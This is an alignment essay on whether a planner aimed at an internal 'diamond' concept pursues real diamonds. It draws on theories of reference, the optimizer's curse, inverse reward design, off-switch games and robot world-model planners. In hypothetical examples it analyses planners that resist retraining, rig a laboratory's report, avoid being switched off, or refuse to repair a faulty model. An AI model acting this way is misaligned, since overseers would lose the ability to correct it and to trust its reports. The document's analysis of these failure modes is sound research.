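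Ruth Millikan explains what a representation means by looking at the systems that use it. When a frog sees a small, dark, moving thing, its visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system responds by flicking out the tongue. The prey-catching system exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it did when the signal coincided with food. Millikan therefore takes the signal to mean "frog food here", so a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has made an error. Karen Neander disagrees, arguing that evolution can't have selected the frog's eye for responding to nutrition because the eye has never been sensitive to it. She takes the signal to mean "small, dark, moving thing", so the frog has represented the pellet correctly.

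The same disagreement arises about the vault. Suppose training rewarded a system for stones that a laboratory later confirmed as diamonds, but the system's detector only ever responded to sparkle. On Millikan's account, the concept means "diamond", because the rest of the system needed it to correspond to diamonds, and applying it to glass is an error. If Neander's account applies to the detector, the concept means "sparkling stone", which makes the glass a correct match. She offers that account only for perception, though, so a planner's more abstract concepts may fall outside it. If the laboratory never tested the stones and training rewarded whatever looked right, even Millikan's account seems to give "sparkling stone". To work out what a concept refers to, engineers would therefore need to know what the training signal responded to as well as what the concept does.

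In *Teleosemantics!*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2023) adopts the functional account without its emphasis on biology. He holds that a symbol means whatever some optimisation process has shaped it to reflect accurately. He had been puzzled that a map is about its territory but the territory isn't about the map, even though each carries the same amount of information about the other, since the standard measure of shared information is symmetric. He explains the difference by noting that the mapmaker selects the map to fit the territory and doesn't change the territory to fit the map.

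He prefers this to the view that a map means whatever it fits best. A blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London might have a detailed mental map of their surroundings that is entirely wrong. The map fits nothing nearby, but it is still a map of their surroundings because its purpose is to represent them accurately.

Training adjusts the diamond concept to fit the stones. Retargeting adds an optimisation process that works in the opposite direction, with the planner looking for stones that fit the concept. Demski's account can still treat the concept as being about diamonds, since training shaped it to reflect them. But the planner chooses a plan because the concept's reading for it is high, and nothing in the search selects for accuracy. An engineer who judged the concept by how well it did in a system that only made predictions would be relying on selection for accuracy,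 which the planner doesn't apply when it chooses a plan.

The functional account may imply that a language model's concepts don't refer to things in the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that the internal features of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning, the further training that follows, redirects them towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and annotators' ratings. If that is right, the "diamond" direction in a language model represents something like what people take to be diamonds, and a planner aimed at it makes no error when it fools everybody into taking something else for a diamond. Training selected the model for predicting text, so even if it has to keep track of real diamonds to predict what chemists write about them, that tracking was a means to that end. The paper argues that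 a system can still understand things relevant to the world without having representations directed at the world.

The functional account also faces the Swampman objection. Swampman is an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms in a swamp by chance. He talks and argues as Davidson did, but neither natural selection nor learning shaped him, so his brain states lack the functions that come from such a history. On the standard versions of the theory, he therefore has no beliefs, which most people find hard to accept. An artificial counterpart would be a network whose weights matched those of a trained network by chance.

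In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski considers dropping the requirement of a history. A thing could count as optimised if assuming it serves a purpose helps predict its features. Both Swampman and a patch of gas whose atoms briefly spell "1+1=2" would then have thoughts. Requiring a history excludes the gas and, at least at first, Swampman. Demski lets people choose either approach. A commenter proposed looking at causal roles instead, because Swampman has working parts that produce and use representations and the gas has none. The commenter admitted that this might not settle which of several users a representation serves. This question arises for a retargeted system because the engineers have just connected its concept to a new user.

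### When the world model changes

A concept may also refer to nothing, as in Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An agent with such a goal may keep acting on it. Suppose that a planner assigns probability p to the existence of ghosts, that plan a would give them an amount of happiness H(a) if they exist, and that every plan scores 0 if they don't. The score of plan a is then p·H(a). The plans rank the same at p = 0.9 and at p = 0.001, so the planner will keep trying to make ghosts happy until it rules them out completely. All its plans then score 0, and it has no reason to choose one over another.

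In theory this is easy to fix, since a goal can include instructions for a world without ghosts. Demski's clarifications of *The Pointers Problem* explain why a person might be unable to write those instructions. He imagines a society in which almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors and justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by appeal to the ghosts. Someone there who learned that ghosts don't exist might react in any of these ways:

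- They might drop the explanations but otherwise keep their values, and continue to think that lying is bad.
- They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts and keep what was left, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- They might try to work out which values they would have acquired anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

A good model of this person could predict how they would react. But Demski's believer doesn't trust their own reaction in advance and would want to think carefully, or get help, before adopting it. A commenter thought the problem less serious than Demski did, because most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts and would stay the same. That may be true of people, but a planner aimed at a single concept has no other goal to pursue if that concept turns out to refer to nothing.

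A concept can also misdescribe the world without being empty. Many psychologists think that depression isn't a single hidden condition but a set of problems that reinforce one another. Demski imagines an AI that understands all these links and has no variable for depression, but must help people who can think of it only as one thing. It shouldn't aim to convince them that their depression is cured, and it would do poorly if it adopted their cruder model. He suggests that the AI should use models whose estimates, in people's own view, track what they care about, which here is the true level of depression and not merely their opinion of it. People can believe this of someone who knows more than they do, as a patient may trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are above their own.

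Peter de Blanc addressed the single-agent version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model distinguishes. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, a goal written in terms of the old states may no longer be defined. De Blanc translates between the states of the two models, using probabilities where the match is inexact, and chooses the translation that makes the models behave as similarly as possible. Each new state then gets the average value of the old states it corresponds to.

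For example, suppose the diamond planner's old model has two kinds of stone and only one test, which is whether a stone sparkles. "Diamonds" sparkle 95% of the time and are worth 1, while "worthless stones" sparkle 5% of the time and are worth 0. The new model has four kinds of stone, and the planner translates each into the old model's terms by how often it sparkles.

| Kind of stone in the new model | How often it sparkles | Translation into the old model | Value |
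|---|---|---|---|
| Cut diamond | 95% | Diamond | 1 |
| Glass stone | 95% | Diamond | 1 |
| Dusty cut diamond | 50% | Half diamond, half worthless stone | 0.5 |
| Uncut diamond | 5% | Worthless stone | 0 |

The planner's new model represents glass and diamond as different materials, but the planner values them equally. The translation keeps the distinctions the old model could draw, so it also keeps the old model's mistakes. If the old model had also included a scratch test, the glass would have matched neither kind exactly, and the planner would have had to choose the closer one.

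The researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed to avoid repeated translation by giving the agent a base ontology that never changes. It consists of a set of states, a reward r for each state, and rules that limit what can follow what without fixing the exact probabilities. The agent can consider many detailed hypotheses about the world, each with its own states, but every hypothesis h must come with an interpretation f_h that assigns each of its states to a state of the base ontology and respects the rules. The reward of a detailed state s is then

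r_h(s) = r(f_h(s))

so the goal is defined under every hypothesis the agent can entertain, including ones it hasn't thought of yet. For the diamond planner, the base ontology might say only that a vault contains some number of diamonds, that diamonds stay where they are unless something moves them, and that a steel file doesn't scratch them. Hypotheses about carbon lattices would have to say which arrangements of atoms count.

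The rule about the file excludes any interpretation that counts the glass stones as diamonds, because a file scratches glass. Without that rule, the agent could have two hypotheses with identical physics that disagree about whether the glass stones are diamonds. No observation could distinguish them, so the agent's choice would depend on the probabilities it started with. This is the disjunction problem within the agent's own beliefs. Kosoy acknowledges that it is unclear how well such agents can learn when observations can't distinguish their hypotheses. The base ontology can also be too rigid. If its rules require ghosts to exist, the agent can never consider a world without them. If it includes a state with no ghosts, the designers must decide beforehand how much value to assign to that state.

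Wentworth hopes that the structure of the world largely determines what a concept refers to. If natural abstractions exist, a concept refers to a pattern in the environment that any capable learner would have reason to summarise. Grouping glass with diamond leads to bad predictions about hardness, heat and fire, so a human chemist and an AI should both form a category for crystalline carbon, and engineers could match the two categories. Wentworth accepts that some concepts, such as ghosts, have no match, but he expects these cases to be fairly rare. He also thinks that a good matching method would report them as failures instead of returning a wrong answer.

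*A Test Suite for Concepts* describes a concept as binding to reality when it helps an agent make good predictions about new examples. The post criticizes work on natural abstractions for focusing on gases, dogs and trees and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness, which are closer to what people would want an AI to pursue. Its own list of test cases ends with monogamy and consciousness. A commenter worried that chairs may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. That would make "chair" depend on what its users want to do, and many human values may be like that.

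Diamonds don't have this problem, but natural abstractions may still not settle what the planner's concept refers to. A cut diamond is both crystalline carbon and a sparkling stone, and "sparkling stone" is also a useful category for predicting what catches the light or what people will admire. The hypothesis makes it likely that a capable system has a concept of crystalline carbon somewhere, and it rules out many arbitrary candidates, such as "diamond or fox". But the engineers can't use it to determine which of the two natural categories is represented by the direction they have found.

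### What a theory of reference changes

A follower of Millikan and a follower of Neander can agree about every number in the planner's calculation, and both will predict that a search that reads the concept's response will prefer glass to mining. They disagree only about whether the planner made a mistake. The planner's choice depends on the number that reaches the evaluator, so it is the same under any theory of content. Someone can therefore predict the system by studying its wiring, training and world model, without asking what the concept means.

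Some philosophers support this deflationary attitude. In a discussion under the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan wrote that none of the existing informational or functional theories picks out the precise, determinate contents that people ordinarily assume mental representations have. If she is right, there may be no fact about whether the concept means "diamond" or "sparkling stone" beyond the facts about what triggers it, how the system uses it and how it developed.

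But an error can only be measured against a standard, which here depends on what the concept refers to. Wentworth's guarantee depends on ε, the evaluator's largest error. If the concept refers to diamonds, its reading of the glass plan is off by 9. If it refers to diamonds or glass stones, and the plan produces nine stones, the reading is exact. With the figures in the original comparison, ε is then 0, and the planner has provably chosen the best plan by a standard its engineers would reject.

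The standard also affects what the engineers should do next. If training shaped the concept to track diamonds, and it misfires on glass because training included too few examples, more training of the same kind should improve it. If training rewarded sparkle, more of the same training will make the planner better at producing glass, so the engineers need a different training signal or a different target. A deflationist can describe both cases without the word "reference", but must still mention the same facts about training that Millikan's theory uses to assign a meaning.

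With diamonds, engineers can avoid the dispute by judging errors against what they mean by "diamond", because they can test a stone on a bench. But retargeting is supposed to work for targets they can't define, such as human welfare, and part of its appeal there is that the system's concept might be better than theirs. When that concept classifies a case differently than they would, they can't assume it is wrong, any more than the patient can assume the psychiatrist is. They need an account of what the concept is supposed to track before they can tell whether the system has discovered something or made an error.

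## Whether a planner would correct a concept it knows to be fallible

A capable planner may discover on its own that its diamond concept sometimes activates in response to glass. It could then test a stone before filling the vault with similar stones, or let someone improve the concept. Whether it has a reason to do either depends on the role the concept plays in its goal.

### The concept as a definition and as evidence

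If the concept defines the planner's goal, a plan is exactly as good as the concept's reading of its outcome. The reading then can't be wrong, so the planner has no reason to correct the concept. If the goal is instead a latent variable, such as the number of real diamonds, the reading is only evidence about it. The planner then has reason to correct the concept, just as a sailor who uses a barometer to predict the weather has reason to repair a stuck needle.

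Suppose the planner is considering a new process for making stones. Its concept reads the result as 9, but the planner knows that the concept can misfire and gives a probability of 0.5 that the stones would be real diamonds. Mining would certainly yield 6. If the concept is evidence, making the stones is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so mining looks better. But the planner could also have a laboratory test a sample first. If the test settles the matter and costs as much as half a diamond, the planner can make the stones if they are real and mine if they aren't, which is worth

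0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 7

so it tests first. If the concept is the definition, making the stones is worth 9 whatever they consist of, and paying for the test would only reduce this to 8.5.

A planner that cares about real diamonds won't always test its concept. With these figures, testing is worthwhile only if the probability that the stones are real is between 1/6 and 11/12. Below that range the planner mines without testing, and above it the planner makes the stones without testing. A planner that wants real diamonds but is 95% sure of its concept therefore behaves just like one that wants a high reading.

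The two planners also respond differently if engineers offer to retrain the concept so that it no longer fires at glass. For the planner that treats the concept as evidence, accurate retraining is worth 7.5, the same as a free test. The planner that treats the concept as the definition predicts that, after retraining, it would go back to mining if the stones turned out to be glass. Under its present concept, that future scores 6, against 9 for making the stones, so it will resist retraining if it takes later changes of goal into account.

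A planner can also treat its concept as evidence about the wrong thing. Suppose the planner's goal is a favourable report from an honest laboratory that will inspect the vault at the end. Suppose also that, for 0.5, the planner can rig the laboratory to report nine diamonds whatever it finds.

| Planner's goal | Neither test nor rig | Test a sample first | Rig the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high reading from its concept | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
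| Real diamonds | 6 | 7 | 5.5 |
| A report of diamonds | 6 | 7 | 8.5 |

The third planner willingly corrects its concept, and if rigging were impossible, nobody could distinguish it from the second. But it has only replaced the concept with the report as its definition of a diamond. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a general form of this problem in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). An agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning. Armstrong argues that the problem is fully solvable for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions. The planner that wants real diamonds has no reason to rig anything, because its actions can reveal what the stones are made of but can't change what counts as a diamond.

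A retargeted search with nothing added belongs in the first row because it uses the concept's reading as its score. Turner's claim that reflective agents avoid fooling themselves could apply only to the second row, if it applies at all.

### The optimizer's curse

A planner that treats readings as evidence can still suffer from the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, because it is usually one with a positive error. With 30 options, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by about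 2 on average, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The effect shrinks if the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) explains that a simulation error had made the disappointment look too small. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

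Disappointment doesn't necessarily mean the choice was worse. If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the highest is still the best bet. But the choice can be worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter under the same essay on beating the curse gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine labels each have a random error equal to the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice, and the highest of them is 60. Each of these nine boxes contains 45 coins, so someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than if they had picked the one labeled 50.

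More searching can make this worse. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* describes a simulation in which examining more options lowered the average true value of the chosen one, and with enough searching the result was worse than a random pick. The more points the search samples, the more likely one from a noisy region will look better than the true maximum.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule, and to rank the options by the result. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is

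m + s² / (s² + e²) × (reading − m)

where m is the average true value of plans of this kind, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the reading's errors. The noisier the reading, the more the formula shrinks it towards the average.

Suppose m is 5 and s is 2. The planner has mined many times, so its reading of 6 for mining has almost no error and stays at 6. Its reading for the new stones is 9, but it thinks e, the standard deviation of the errors in readings for untried processes, is 4. The fraction is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, and the corrected estimate is 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.8, which is below 6, so the planner mines. If it thought e was 1, the fraction would be 0.8, the corrected estimate would be 8.2, and it would make the stones.

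### What the planner has to know about its errors

The calculation therefore depends on how well the planner knows its own errors. It can estimate the average and the spread of true values partly from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, finds this kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis in Smith and Winkler's article and in another published a year later. The size of the errors is harder to estimate. A planner that checked its concept on a thousand stones from the mine would conclude that the concept is excellent, but the check would only show this for stones from the mine.

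A bell curve may also be the wrong shape, because the concept might be nearly perfect on most stones and completely wrong about a few. Suppose that one untried process in 1,000 yields real diamonds that read as 9, and one in 100 yields glass with the same reading. The chance that a process with a reading of 9 makes diamonds is 1/11, or about 9%, so the planner mines without testing. If the planner wrongly believes that only one process in 100,000 yields such glass, it calculates a chance of 99% and makes the stones, also without testing. In both cases the planner uses Bayes' rule correctly and wants real diamonds.

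Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure when someone optimises for it. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he withdrew the claim and argued that Bayesian reasoning doesn't fully defeat even that form. Armstrong, whose work Demski was discussing, replied under the post that the true goal must be among the possibilities the agent considers, so he uses a set large enough to be confident that nothing is missing.

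The *AISC team report* gives a practical reason for doubt. The best plans usually take an agent outside the situations where its designers have a lot of data about true value. The agent then has to rely on its prior beliefs about how far to trust its measure, which are hard to specify. For the diamond planner, a good prior would have to cover kinds of glass that neither it nor the engineers have seen.

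### Inverse reward design

A laboratory can tell the planner that its stones are glass, but not whether glass would satisfy its goal. The planner may be uncertain about that goal as well as about the stones, and a theory of what its concept refers to may not match what the engineers wanted. If the planner is supposed to pursue what the engineers wanted, it needs some way to infer that.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as an observation about what its designer wants. The designer chose that function with certain situations in mind, and it is informative only about those. In their model, a designer whose true preferences are w* chooses the stated reward w with probability proportional to

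exp(β × E[true value of the robot's behaviour | w, training environment])

where the true value is the value according to w*, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot works backwards from the stated reward to a probability distribution over true preferences. If two candidates for the true preferences would value the behaviour in training equally, the stated reward can't favour either.

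One test of this uses a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer doesn't think of lava, which covers 5% of the test maps. A robot that takes the reward literally often drives through the lava. A second robot infers that the stated reward gives no information about lava, since any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training. It plans for the worst of the plausible reward functions and so goes around the lava.

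In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agreed in training, but one of them registers lava as the target. The robot that takes its reward literally may drive to a lava cell. The other robot treats the two sensors as equally likely to be the one the designer meant, so it prefers a target on which both agree.

In the hardest version, which is closest to retargeting, the designer built no detector for lava, and the robot got 50 numbers for each map cell. The method worked well when the reward depended directly on these numbers. It did much worse when the reward depended on the output of a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and target, because the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target before the robot evaluated it. A planner that perceives stones only through its diamond concept would have the same problem.

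If the method were applied to retargeting, the planner would treat the engineers' choice of concept as evidence of what they want. If they tested the concept only on diamonds, gravel and coal, then "crystalline carbon" and "sparkling stone" would explain their choice equally well. A vault of glass that reads 9 would be worth 0 on the first hypothesis and 9 on the second, while mined diamonds would be worth 6 on both. A planner that chooses the option with the best worst case would therefore mine diamonds, since they are worth at least 6 and the glass could be worth 0.

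Planning for the worst case matters here because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that maximises its expected reward acts as if it were certain of the average reward function. If such a planner can't learn anything before it acts and gives "sparkling stone" a probability of 0.9, it expects a reward of 8.1 from the glass and makes it. But a cautious planner also gives up good opportunities. It would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if its designer had never mentioned gold, and it might reject a genuine process for making diamonds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem. They also warn against expecting the method to perform well unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

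*Finding Goals in the World Model* outlines a design that combines retargeting with this kind of inference. It starts from an idea similar to Wentworth's, with a search that engineers write by hand. One program would look for the human operator in the world model and estimate how that person makes decisions. Another would infer what the operator wants, favouring simple utility functions that rate the operator's decisions above most random ones. The planner would then pursue the inferred utility function. Its concept of the operator's values would serve as evidence, which it could revise as its world model improved. The authors don't yet know how to identify a person, or any other computation, inside a neural network's world model, and they worry that the first program might pick out a chess computer or a thermometer instead of the operator.

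### The objection from full updating

Asking people works like sending a sample to the laboratory. Suppose a person can cancel the new process and send the planner back to mining, and can always tell what the engineers would accept. Compared with mining, the stones are worth 3 more if they are acceptable and 6 less if they aren't. If both are equally likely, going ahead without asking loses 1.5 on average. Letting the person decide gains 3 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, which averages to a gain of 1.5. The planner therefore has a reason to preserve the person's power to cancel.

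*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) derives this incentive from a robot's uncertainty about its own utility function when a human can switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain. The diamond example shows why. If the person judges correctly with probability q and the planner is certain that the stones are acceptable, it gains 3 by going ahead and only 3q by asking. With even odds, asking is worth 4.5q − 3, so it beats mining as long as the person is right more than two-thirds of the time.

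In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human is the robot's only source of information about its goal, which the paper notes is an important limitation. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, made this into a general objection to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour people prefer.

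According to this argument, an uncertain AI defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. If their behaviour reflects what they know, the AI can learn it by watching them. Once it has learned everything it can, it will act as though its goal were fixed, averaging over any uncertainty that evidence can't resolve. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now, because it expects to serve the goal better by staying on and learning the rest.

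Defenders of the approach reply that this is harmless if the true goal was among the AI's hypotheses from the start. The AI would then end up knowing what people want, and people who switched it off would be making a mistake by their own standards. The objection therefore depends on the possibility that the true goal was missing. This reply seems to me to identify the problem without solving it, which won't much reassure engineers who chose retargeting because they couldn't specify the goal themselves.

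For example, suppose the engineers want only diamonds that formed naturally, but the planner's only hypotheses are "sparkling stone" and "crystalline carbon". It sees them throw away glass and becomes almost certain that they want crystalline carbon. It then builds a machine that makes synthetic diamonds, and the engineers try to switch the planner off. Neither hypothesis explains their reaction, so the planner attributes it to human error. The planner's corrected concept is still wrong, but it no longer has a reason to defer to the engineers.

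In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the AI and the human different information. They find that even an AI that assists a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid being switched off. For instance, a planner that has tested its stones may know they are real, while the person at the switch sees only stones that glitter suspiciously. More surprisingly, letting the two communicate a limited amount can make the AI defer less. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a similar situation where the AI is unsure what the human wants and the human is unsure what the AI's actions would do. Its examples include a coding agent that has read a program its supervisor hasn't.

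*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with almost any settled goal will treat the possibility of human override as a drawback. The exception is an agent that has calibrated uncertainty about its goal and regards human interventions as reasonably rational, and so as evidence about that goal. This exception weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational. The paper also mentions a proposal by Thornley that doesn't require uncertainty about the goal. Engineers would instead give the agent incomplete preferences that leave it neutral between shorter and longer runs.

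### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work deals with the missing hypothesis more directly. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, describes how features and concepts can shift as the world changes, which it calls model splintering. A concept that was clear in training can then be extended in several ways. For example, "diamond" splinters into "crystalline carbon" and "sparkling stone" when the planner first encounters glass that sparkles like diamond. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept safely to the new situation. *Concept extrapolation key posts* argues that this is unavoidable because training data are always insufficient, and gives the extreme example of having to define human beings in terms of quantum fields.

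The method generates several candidate continuations and either chooses among them or finds a plan that works well under all of them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried it on a video game in which an agent runs through obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere.

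The standard agent reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels, barely more than a program that just kept moving right (55.50%). In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it. The other agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward. An algorithm compared what it had seen there with the training data and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person picked the correct goal after seeing one picture for each, the agent trained on that goal got the coin in 71.70%.

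The agent received no reward in the new levels, and one answer from a person was enough to settle the standard. But the test used one simple game with two obvious candidates for that standard, and the company where Armstrong worked owns the algorithm, which makes the result harder for others to check. The agent also missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

Asking a person would be harder with diamonds. Pictures of a vault full of diamonds and a vault full of glass may look the same, so the planner would have to explain the difference, for instance by reporting that a steel file scratches one set of stones. For an abstract concept such as human welfare, it isn't clear what the planner could show anyone. Averaging the candidates isn't a safe substitute for asking. The glass that reads 9 averages 4.5 across "sparkling stone" and "crystalline carbon", which is less than the 6 from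 mining, but a bigger pile of glass that reads 13 averages 6.5, so the planner would choose it over mining. Taking the lower of the two values, as the cautious robot in Lavaland does, avoids this problem but makes the planner cautious in the way described earlier.

Concept extrapolation has an advantage over a fixed list of hypotheses because the planner can form new candidates when it encounters something new. But if the glass process exists only in a plan the planner is considering, the planner hasn't encountered it yet, so it has to notice while planning that its concept is about to splinter.

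### Refusing to repair a faulty model

In the cases so far, a planner that wanted real diamonds was willing to correct any mistake it could recognise. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* describes an agent that recognises a mistake but refuses to correct it. It refuses because a decision to repair its world model is also a plan, which it evaluates with the unrepaired model.

In the post's example, the designers want to stop an agent from deceiving people or secretly modifying itself. They train its world model to predict a disaster whenever it does such things. The disasters never happen, but the designers make sure that further training doesn't remove the false prediction. The agent learns enough about its own training to know all this. It then considers an edit that would fix the prediction:

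1. The agent predicts that, after the edit, it would go on to do some of the forbidden things.
2. The world model is still unedited, so it predicts that disaster would follow.
3. The edit gets a terrible score, and the agent rejects it.

The post doesn't present this as a safety proposal. It suggests only that such an agent may be possible to build, though very challenging.

The same thing could happen to a planner that wants real diamonds. Suppose its model wrongly predicts that digging in an eastern mine would flood the vault, a loss worth 100 diamonds, when the mine is safe and would yield 20 a year. If the planner repaired its model, it would dig there. But it judges the repair using the unrepaired model, which scores digging there at −100 and digging in the usual mine at 6, so it keeps the error. The planner isn't mistaken about its goal, and its concept of a diamond isn't at fault.

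A planner that knows its model is wrong repairs it if that knowledge affects its scores. If the knowledge is somewhere in the model but the search uses only the prediction of a flood, the planner rejects the repair. If the planner treats the prediction as evidence and assigns probability r to its being wrong, the repair is worth 20r − 100(1 − r), which is more than 6 if r is above about 0.88. A survey that settles the question but lowers the score by 0.5 is worthwhile if r is between about 0.04 and 0.995. Below that range the planner stays with the usual mine, and above it the planner repairs the model and digs in the east without a survey.

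In many systems the planner doesn't decide whether to learn, because a training process adjusts the world model whenever its predictions fail. One commenter on the post observes that people and companies get results despite poor models, mostly by trial and error. But a planner that expects a flood won't try the eastern mine, so it never sees the prediction fail.

Engineers could get around this by giving the planner a survey of the mine. A planner that fully believed in the flood would expect the survey to confirm it, so it would have no reason to avoid reading the survey. It would have a reason only if it predicted that the survey would wrongly show the mine to be safe and lead it to dig, and that the vault would then flood.

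## Planners that search toward a goal written in their own representation

Some robots already choose actions by predicting the outcomes and comparing them with a target in their own representation. A neural network learns the representation, and engineers write the search by hand. These robots are the closest working systems to a retargeted planner, which would pursue a concept that engineers had found inside it. The robots' target comes instead from a photograph of the finished task, which they convert into their own representation.

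### From a goal image to an action

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a planner of this kind from Meta called V-JEPA 2-AC. It has two networks. The encoder turns a camera image into an encoding, a grid of about 360,000 numbers. The predictor takes an encoding, the position of the robot's arm and an action, and forecasts the encoding of the next image. Planning goes as follows:

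1. The encoder converts the current camera image and the goal image into encodings.
2. The planner samples many possible action sequences at random (800 in the robot trials).
3. For each sequence, the predictor forecasts the encoding of the image the camera will see at the end.
4. The planner measures how far each forecast is from the goal's encoding and keeps the sequences that come closest.
5. It samples new sequences similar to those and repeats the process for several rounds.
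6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

Steps 2 to 5 are known as the cross-entropy method, or CEM. The planner is looking for the action sequence

a* = argmin_a ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where z is the encoding of the current image, z_g is the encoding of the goal image, s is the position of the arm and P is the predictor. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. If encodings had only three numbers and the goal were (4, 0, 2), a forecast of (3, 1, 2) would be at a distance of 2. Nothing in the formula refers to where the cup or the box really is.

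### Meta's robot planners

V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder has about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video by filling in hidden parts of the picture. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, with no labels for the task or its success. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each, and compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations.

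| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the planner three goal images in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. They limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the training data, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. These choices helped the planner by keeping its search close to situations like those in the predictor's training data.

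*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with a predictor of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on data from 12 kinds of robot. It plans toward a single image of the final state. On a real arm, the largest version succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The pick-and-place rate is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but the new system had no intermediate images to guide it. Size helped, since versions with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

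Zholus and colleagues also found that the predictor's error on unfamiliar scenes falls predictably with more training, and that lower error correlates with better planning. But they measured this error on recorded action sequences, while a planner chooses sequences because their predicted outcomes are good, and so tends to choose ones that would turn out worse than predicted.

### Longer searches and worse plans

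Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens by carrying out a planner's current plan after every round of its search. In one simulated task, Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms to reach the place shown in the goal image. The planner used CEM with DINO-WM, a publicly released world model. Over 148 problems, its success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal shrank throughout.

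During its 30 rounds, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but it finished with a failing plan on 64 of these (52%). In every case where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failing one had the better predicted score. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

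They traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action would cause. Its error on ordinary test data looked normal, but the search chose actions that were far too large because their mistaken forecasts landed closest to the goal.

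This is the optimizer's curse in a working planner. After 10 rounds, 85% of a difference in predicted score between two candidate plans carried over to their real outcomes, but after 20 rounds only 44% did. By then the remaining candidates all had high predicted scores, and the planner was choosing between them mainly by the model's errors.

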